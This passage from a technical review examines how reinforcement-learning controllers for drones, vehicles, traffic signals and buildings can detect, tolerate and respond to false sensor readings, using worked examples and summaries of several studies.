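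Such attacks have also worked outside simulation. In *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature*, Kim, Narendran and colleagues (2024) report that a real drone left its planned path while its reported readings stayed close to normal.

### What outside evidence adds

The ceiling applies to a particular record, so a monitor can raise it by adding a measurement that the corruption doesn't control. Let $Z$ be the original record and $M$ the outside measurement. The divergence of the two together is

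$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{Z,M}\,\|\,Q_{Z,M}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Z\,\|\,Q_Z) + \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim P}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{M\mid Z}\,\|\,Q_{M\mid Z})\big].$$

If the original records match perfectly, the first term is zero, so detection depends on the second term, which measures how far $M$ departs from what the record would normally imply.

Different kinds of evidence expose different faults. The table applies four of them to the plant from the worked example, after the fault has started:

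| Fault | Second position sensor | Authenticated messages | Separately measured reward | Test signal in the actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads 4 too high | Detects it | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it |
| Sensor stuck at 0, plant at 3 | Detects it | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Old recording replaces the readings in transit | Detects it if the positions differ | Detects it if messages carry a protected time or counter | Detects it if the true rewards differ from those expected | Detects it |

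A second sensor can reveal a bias that the controller's own data cannot. Suppose a vehicle's position sensor develops a 1 m bias, and the difference between its readings and a second sensor's normally has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. With a 5% false-alarm rate, one comparison detects the bias 64% of the time, and the average of four independent comparisons detects it 99% of the time. Detecting a 0.1 m bias 99% of the time would require averaging 400 independent comparisons.

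This calculation holds only if the bias doesn't affect the second sensor. Two satellite receivers on the same drone could both accept the same false signal, so a different type of sensor is safer. A camera could check the position, but Kim and colleagues point out that cameras are useless in fog, smoke or at night. A barometer works in those conditions but measures only height. Extra sensors also give little protection if an attacker can alter all their readings inside the drone's software. For power grids, Shereen and colleagues suggest redundant frequency measurements, since an operator can check the frequency at neighbouring points in the same area.

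A sensor can attach a cryptographic code to each message so the controller can check who sent it and whether anyone changed it on the way. This assumes that the sending device hasn't been compromised and that its key is secret. Shereen and colleagues note that several common grid protocols don't require authentication, and that an attacker who compromises the end device can send false measurements even when messages are authenticated. The code also doesn't show whether a measurement is correct, so false readings from a broken sensor would still pass the check.

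Running the controller on secure hardware can stop an attacker from changing its calculations but, as Kim and colleagues explain, doesn't by itself protect the data that travel between components.

Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the controller has no independent measure of its reward while in use. With such a measure, the biased sensor in the worked example would cause a lasting TD error, which would reveal the bias. This works only if the reward sensor is itself trustworthy and the corruption changes the reward. A reward that comes only at the end of a flight would reveal the corruption too late to prevent damage.

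**Test signals.** In dynamic watermarking, a controller adds a small random signal $\phi_t$ to each action and checks whether the readings respond to it. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a simulated robot arm that uses camera images and works near a moving human arm. One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and another predicts how those numbers should change after the action plus the test signal. Replayed images contain the response to an old signal, $\phi'_t$, so the prediction error gains a term that depends on $\phi'_t - \phi_t$.

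In the worked example, suppose the prediction error and the test signal both have a standard deviation of 0.1. A replay triples the variance of the prediction error, from 0.01 to 0.03, which adds about 0.22 nats per step. The test signal also keeps the plant moving around its target, which lowers the reward by an average of 0.013 per step. A signal a tenth as strong would reduce the reward by only a hundredth as much, but it would add only 0.0001 nats per step. With that weaker signal, an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate could detect at most 12% of replays over 100 steps.

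Designers therefore need to choose the signal's strength carefully, and they may need to vary it with the situation. *DynaMark* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the strength for industrial machine tools. Parameshwaran and colleagues do the same for the robot arm and penalise the learning algorithm when the arm comes too close to the person.

Test signals also help detect two faults that a forward model alone can miss. If a sensor is stuck at 0, the signal moves the plant but the reading doesn't change. If readings are delayed while a vehicle moves at constant speed, the signal makes successive actions differ, which exposes the delay. A constant bias remains hidden, because the biased reading still changes by the right amount whenever the plant moves.

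The method works only if the attacker can't observe the signal. An attacker who could observe it could include the expected response in the false readings. Parameshwaran and colleagues also assume that the sensors in the arm's joints are trustworthy.

### Comparing records at both ends

A direct way to find corruption between the sensor and the controller is to record each value at both ends and compare the records. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this during training, when a simulator and a learning algorithm exchange readings, actions and rewards. Such exchanges have gone wrong in practice. One version of the widely used Gymnasium library, when run in one mode, left the first reward out of most episode statistics without an error message.

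Gou and Lu trained PPO controllers on four simulated tasks and injected up to 23 kinds of fault into the data exchanged between controller and simulation. The faults included replacing a value with zero or the previous step's value, rounding it, and falsely reporting that an episode had ended. A fault corrupted a single value in some runs and every value it could reach in others.

Gou and Lu recorded both ends on three of the tasks. Comparing the two records caught the fault in all 585 runs that had it and identified the first wrong value each time. The comparison raised no false alarms in 81 runs without such a fault, and it added a median of 3% to the training time on Pendulum. The perfect detection rate was guaranteed, because they define these faults as differences between the two records. The experiment's useful findings are the absence of false alarms and the small increase in training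 time.

The usual check, whether the controller learned to earn a high return, missed most of the faults. Unless every value was wrong, requiring a minimum improvement caught at most 10% of runs, and comparing the return with that of ten fault-free runs caught at most 21%. Random variation between training runs hid the effects. On HalfCheetah, a single wrong value changed the final return by a median of 85, but the standard deviation between runs with different random seeds was 146.

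Of the 728 faulty runs that passed both checks, 723 produced controllers that performed well in a clean test, scoring no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free average. Almost all of them had different final parameters, though, and false rewards made the training logs wrong. When every reward on Pendulum was replaced by zero, the logged return was 0, the best possible, but the controllers scored between −1,196 and −1,639.

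These results concern training, and Gou and Lu compared the records only after each run had ended. An alarm for a working controller would have to compare them continuously, and the sensor's record would have to be protected from anyone who might alter the messages. The alarm would also miss any error already present in the sensor's record. For example, if a drone's satellite receiver accepts a spoofed signal, it calculates a false position, and the records at both ends contain that same position.

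## Training controllers to tolerate false readings, and acting on an alarm

Some false readings leave no trace in the controller's data, and an alarm can take time to detect the others. So researchers also train controllers to keep working when their readings are false. This training can reduce the damage done before an alarm goes off, but it can also change the signals the alarm depends on.

### Training with simulated faults

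The simplest method is to include faults in the training simulation. Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, trained a deep Q-network to choose which lanes get a green light at a simulated junction. Its inputs were queue lengths, and a failed detector reported an empty lane. A controller trained without failures became very unreliable when detectors failed.

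They added three protections besides training with failures. For each group of lanes that get a green light together, the controller received only the longest queue, so one failed detector often made no difference. It also received the time since each group's last green light, which a detector fault can't affect. They also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so that the controller wouldn't rely too much on any one input.

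The table shows average travel times in seconds. Both versions trained with the failures they faced in the test.

| Detector failures | Without network dropout | With network dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Short failures of single detectors | 314.5 | 222.3 |
| Short failures of whole groups | 355.0 | 286.3 |
| Long failures of single detectors | 258.6 | 233.4 |
| Long failures of whole groups | 436.8 | 280.8 |
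| One detector fails for two hours | 222.9 | 214.6 |
| One group fails for two hours | 241.0 | 234.3 |

With working detectors, the learned controller's travel time was 202 seconds, compared with 300 for a conventional controller that responds to traffic. With network dropout, the learned controller was faster in all six failure tests than the conventional controller was with working detectors. Without dropout, it was slower in three of the six, so training with faults was not enough by itself. The test covered only one junction and the kinds of failure used in training.

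### Training against an adversary

Random faults often miss the situations where a false reading does the most harm. Shi, Pei and colleagues studied this in *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025), using four simulated vehicles merging from a main road and a ramp. Each vehicle receives readings of the relative position and speed of up to four neighbours.

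They first trained controllers with random errors in these readings, then froze them and trained an adversary to minimise the vehicles' total reward. Which vehicle misjudged which neighbour was random, and the adversary chose the size of the error within a limit. The adversary lowered the reward of their most robust controller from −0.14 to −5.72. The collision rate hardly changed, but the vehicles took longer to merge.

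In the main experiment, the adversary and the vehicles learned together. Each vehicle also had a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier readings. One step runs as follows:

1. The recurrent network receives the new readings and updates its memory.
2. For each neighbour, it outputs the probability that the reading is false and an estimate of the true position and speed.
3. The controller receives the original readings, the probabilities and the estimates, and outputs an acceleration.

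The recurrent network can learn from correct answers because the simulator has the true positions and speeds.

| Method | Faults | Collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 11.3% | 0.30 |
| Ordinary training | Adversary | 22.9% | −2.36 |
| Improved training, no recurrent network | Adversary | 15.1% | −1.07 |
| Improved training with recurrent network | Adversary | 12.5% | −0.38 |

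The full method reduced the collision rate by 10.4 percentage points, of which 7.8 came from the improved training and 2.6 from the recurrent network. In the improved training, the critics received the true states while the controllers received the altered readings, so these critics can't serve as monitors on a real vehicle.

The recurrent network provides an alarm of its own. It flagged 95.8% of the false readings and 0.06% of the correct ones, and it reduced the average position error from 9.1 m to 3.4 m. An average error of 9.1 m is large, however, and smaller errors are probably harder to detect. In one example where the error grew by 1 m per step, the network flagged it three steps after onset, when the reading was 4 m off and the network's own estimate was 1.4 m off.

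The controller had also partly adapted to the specific adversary it trained against. In a further test, Shi and colleagues used the controller from the best of six training runs. Its collision rate was 2.4% without faults, 6.8% against the training adversary and 10.4% under random faults. Its reward was also lower under random faults than against the adversary, although the adversary was supposed to be the harder case.

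Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoid training an adversary. They instead train a second critic to estimate the lowest return that false readings within a limit could cause. Its training target is

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \min_{a \in A_{\text{adv}}(s_{t+1})} \underline{Q}(s_{t+1}, a),$$

where $A_{\text{adv}}$ contains every action that a permitted false reading could lead the controller to take. The controller learns to increase this worst-case value along with the ordinary one. If every reading in the one-dimensional worked example may be off by up to 1, the worst-case value at $x = 0$ is −2.9, while the ordinary value is 0.

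Liang and colleagues report that their method earned 20% more reward on a simulated walking robot under the strongest attack than an earlier method with a trained adversary, and used about half as many training samples. The earlier controller had learned to hop on one leg, which they interpret as a possible sign that it had overfit to its adversary.

### A curriculum of increasingly strong attacks

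*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* uses TD errors to train a drone controller. The method has five stages:

1. A DDPG-based controller and an adversary learn together. Each executed action is 90% the controller's and 10% the adversary's.
2. An algorithm uses the gradients of an ordinary DDPG controller to find harmful changes to the readings, up to a limit $\varepsilon$ that starts at 2.0.
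3. The critic's TD errors on these altered readings form one distribution. A frozen copy of the critic provides a reference distribution, which at first comes from unaltered readings.
4. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, and the updated critic then guides the controller and the adversary.
5. After a fixed number of flights, the adapted critic's errors become the new reference. The limit rises by 0.25 and steps 2 to 4 repeat, until $\varepsilon$ reaches 5.0.

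To calculate the Wasserstein distance, the program sorts both sets of errors and averages the differences between matching positions. If the reference errors are 0, 1 and 4 and the new ones are 6, 0 and 3, the differences after sorting are 0, 2 and 2, and the distance is 1.33. The program uses squared TD errors, so an error of −2 counts the same as one of +2.

Sorting also discards which transition produced each error, so a critic could match the reference perfectly while making its largest errors in different situations. This distance is the critic's only training objective during adaptation, so nothing directly requires its output to remain an accurate estimate of the return. Good flight results would show that the critic still guides the controller well, but an alarm based on its value estimates would need to be recalibrated.

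### What the certificate assumes

The paper also derives a "certificate", a limit on how much the return can change under an attack that was absent from training. Let $W$ be the Wasserstein distance between the TD errors under the new attack and those in the last training stage. With probability $1-p$,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{attack}}] - \bar R_K\big| \le \mathrm{Rad}_K + C\,W + \frac{C\,c}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\log\frac{1}{p}}.$$

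Here $\bar R_K$ is the average return over $n$ flights in the last stage, $\mathrm{Rad}_K$ allows for the controller having fitted those flights by chance, and $C$ and $c$ are constants of the task. The result applies to a new attack only if $W$ is small, and checking this requires measuring the TD errors under that attack.

The proof assumes that small changes in a reading cause limited changes in reward and value. It also requires similar TD errors to imply similar transitions, which is doubtful because very different transitions can give the same TD errors. The paper justifies this step with a general property of functions whose output can't change much faster than their input, but that property implies only the converse, that similar transitions give similar TD errors.

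In the worked example, if the sensor is biased from the first step and the reward is computed from its reading, every TD error is zero, just as with accurate readings, so $W = 0$. But the return is −46.7 instead of 0.

The limit may also be too loose to be useful. The paper estimates that the starting critic's value changes by up to about 6 units per unit of change in the reading, compared with 0.5 for ordinary DDPG. These estimates, the proof's formula and an assumed discount factor of 0.99 give a $C$ of about 645 for a 500-step flight, so a distance of 0.1 would allow the return to change by about 64. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the certificate.

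### Why the unprotected controller beat the robust ones

The adapted controller completed 99–100% of its missions under fixed spoofing, compared with 20–24% for the best robust baseline. The unprotected DDPG controller fell between the two. Success meant reaching the goal within 500 steps, so a flight could count as successful even if the drone came dangerously close to an obstacle.

One likely reason the baselines did poorly is that they had trained for different problems. Two had trained against altered actions rather than a lasting position error. Another had trained to keep its actions similar across a wide range of readings, so it might keep avoiding an obstacle after passing it and use up the 500 steps on a long detour. Liang and colleagues also cite Korkmaz, who found that adversarially trained controllers may remain sensitive to new kinds of false readings.

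Caution can't be the whole explanation, because most of the baselines reached the goal under the attack that makes obstacles appear farther away. That attack acts only near obstacles, while fixed spoofing lasts for the whole flight. In the paper's follow-up tests, fixed spoofing uses an offset of only 0.05 units, and the reward counts a drone as having arrived when it is within 0.5 units of the goal. If the main test used the same offset and it didn't accumulate, the offset alone shouldn't have kept the drones from arriving.

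The baselines may also have had too little training. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* gives the number of training flights for one of them as 40 in one passage and 100 in another. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison depends on their implementations and that they still need to test independently trained controllers.

The adapted controller had a smaller advantage from selection. Its training did not include the attack, but the researchers chose the version from $\varepsilon = 4.0$ after comparing three versions, apparently under spoofing. The three versions had similar average rewards, so this choice probably doesn't explain the large gap.

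Under the obstacle attack, the adapted controller needed up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust baseline. It also had the smallest difference between reported and true clearance from obstacles. The paper presents this small difference as evidence that the controller judged risk more accurately. A simpler explanation is that the controller stayed farther from obstacles, and the attack is weaker or inactive at a distance.

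### Does tolerance weaken the alarm?

If a controller's TD errors stay steady under attack, a TD-error alarm has less to detect. This is an inference, because the curriculum paper doesn't test an alarm on the adapted controller. The paper reports that under gradient attacks, the adapted controller's TD errors stayed closer to those of ordinary DDPG than the starting controller's did.

To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose normal TD errors have a standard deviation of 1 and an attack raises all of them by 2. The Wasserstein distance between normal and attacked errors is then 2, and a single error separates attacked from clean steps with an AUROC of 0.92. Ignoring noise, a cumulative sum with a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 5 would raise an alarm at the fourth step. If training reduces the shift to 0.5, the AUROC falls to 0.64 and the sum no longer grows on average.

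The effect could be weaker in practice, because each training stage aligns the TD errors with those of the previous stage rather than with those from clean flights. Small differences can add up over the nine stages it takes to reach $\varepsilon = 4.0$. If each stage left a distance of 0.2, the final errors could be up to 1.8 away from the clean ones.

An operator could avoid the problem by using an alarm that doesn't depend on the adapted critic, such as a forward model or a comparison with a second sensor. Tolerance may still affect a forward model, because a tolerant controller keeps the plant in familiar states, where the model's predictions are more accurate. A controller can also hide a fault by ignoring the faulty sensor, as the retrained walking controller did, and the fault then does no harm until the sensor is needed.

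The highway experiment shows that tolerance and detection can improve together. Its recurrent network was trained partly to identify false readings, while the curriculum method only had to keep TD errors similar. A direct test of how adaptation affects detection would run the same attacks on the ordinary and adapted drone controllers, set both alarms to the same false-alarm rate on clean flights, and compare their detection delays.

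### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the system can do something safer than continue to act on the false reading. The main options are:

| Response | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the reading and keep the last good one | A rule for identifying bad readings | The stored reading becomes outdated |
| Estimate the reading from a model | A correct starting point and other working sensors | Small errors accumulate |
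| Switch to another sensor | A sensor that the corruption doesn't affect | Both sensors may be wrong |
| Hand over to a simple, verified controller | A controller that can work without the false reading | The plant may already be outside its safe range |
| Stop | A safe place and enough distance | The vehicle may stop too late |

Detection delay affects which reading a model should start from. If a slow drift sets off the alarm after 15 steps, the latest 15 readings are already false. The system needs to store older readings and restart its estimate from one taken before the drift. Bayesian change-point detection can help because its estimated run length indicates when the change began. After the restart point, the estimate gets worse with time. If a vehicle travels at 10 m/s and its speed sensor reads 2% too high, the error in its estimated position grows by 0.2 m per second, or 6 m in half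 a minute.

The fallback must not depend on the corrupted sensor. A drone that responds to spoofing by hovering at its GPS position will move whenever the false position drifts. A simple controller, such as the sensor-free walking controller with fixed rhythms, can be a better fallback.

Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, tested rejection rules with a fallback in a simulated building. All five control policies were fixed rules and none was learned. The basic policy increases ventilation when the carbon dioxide reading reaches 1,000 parts per million (ppm). The "fault-aware" policy adds three steps:

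1. It rejects readings outside 380–5,000 ppm and jumps of more than 800 ppm.
2. It takes the median of the last three valid readings.
3. If it has no estimate, it increases ventilation when a room is at least half full.

The basic policy disagreed with an ideal controller, which received the true concentration, on 2.59% of decisions, and the fault-aware policy disagreed on 6.31%. The median caused almost all of the increase because it reacts late when the concentration crosses the threshold. Adding only the rejection rules to the basic policy gave 2.60%, and adding only the fallback changed nothing.

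This is weak evidence against rejection rules, because the simulation hardly tested them. The simulated sensor couldn't report a value outside 380–5,000 ppm, so the range rule had nothing to reject. The drift was also far too slow to cause a jump of 800 ppm. Saad Saoud didn't test a constant bias, and notes that it could do more harm than the random drift in the study.

The wrong decisions had little effect on air quality, energy use or comfort. With eight times the normal drift, the basic policy disagreed with the ideal controller on 7% of decisions, but its comfort score was less than 0.1 points lower on a 100-point scale. Carbon dioxide changes slowly in this model, with a time constant of 45 minutes, so one wrong 15-minute decision does little damage, whereas a moving vehicle allows much less time to correct an error.

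### How far a vehicle travels before it can stop

Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 m/s, its controller acts 20 times a second, and its brakes slow it by 4 m/s². Its braking distance is $10^2/(2 \times 4) = 12.5$ m. The distance it covers before the alarm is its speed times the detection delay:

| Detection delay | Time | Distance before the alarm | Total distance to a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.05 s | 0.5 m | 13 m |
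| 15 steps | 0.75 s | 7.5 m | 20 m |
| 49 steps | 2.45 s | 24.5 m | 37 m |
| 272 steps | 13.6 s | 136 m | 148.5 m |

The 15-step delay comes from the earlier calculation for a slow drift. The 49-step and 272-step delays are about the averages for window statistics and PEDM in *OOD-RL-Bench*. Those detectors ran on a simulated lander, so the distances are only illustrative.

If an obstacle is 30 m ahead when the fault starts, the vehicle has 17.5 m to spare before it must brake. The alarm therefore has to go off within 1.75 seconds, or 35 steps. The first two delays in the table are short enough. With the last two, only a lower speed or a controller that tolerates the fault can prevent a collision.

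Lowering the alarm threshold to gain time would make the vehicle stop for more false alarms. The system could instead slow down at the first weak sign of a fault and stop only when the evidence is strong. At 5 m/s, the braking distance is 3.1 m, and the time available to detect the fault rises from 1.75 to about 5.4 seconds, ignoring the distance covered while slowing down. A false alarm at the lower threshold would then only slow the vehicle for a short time.
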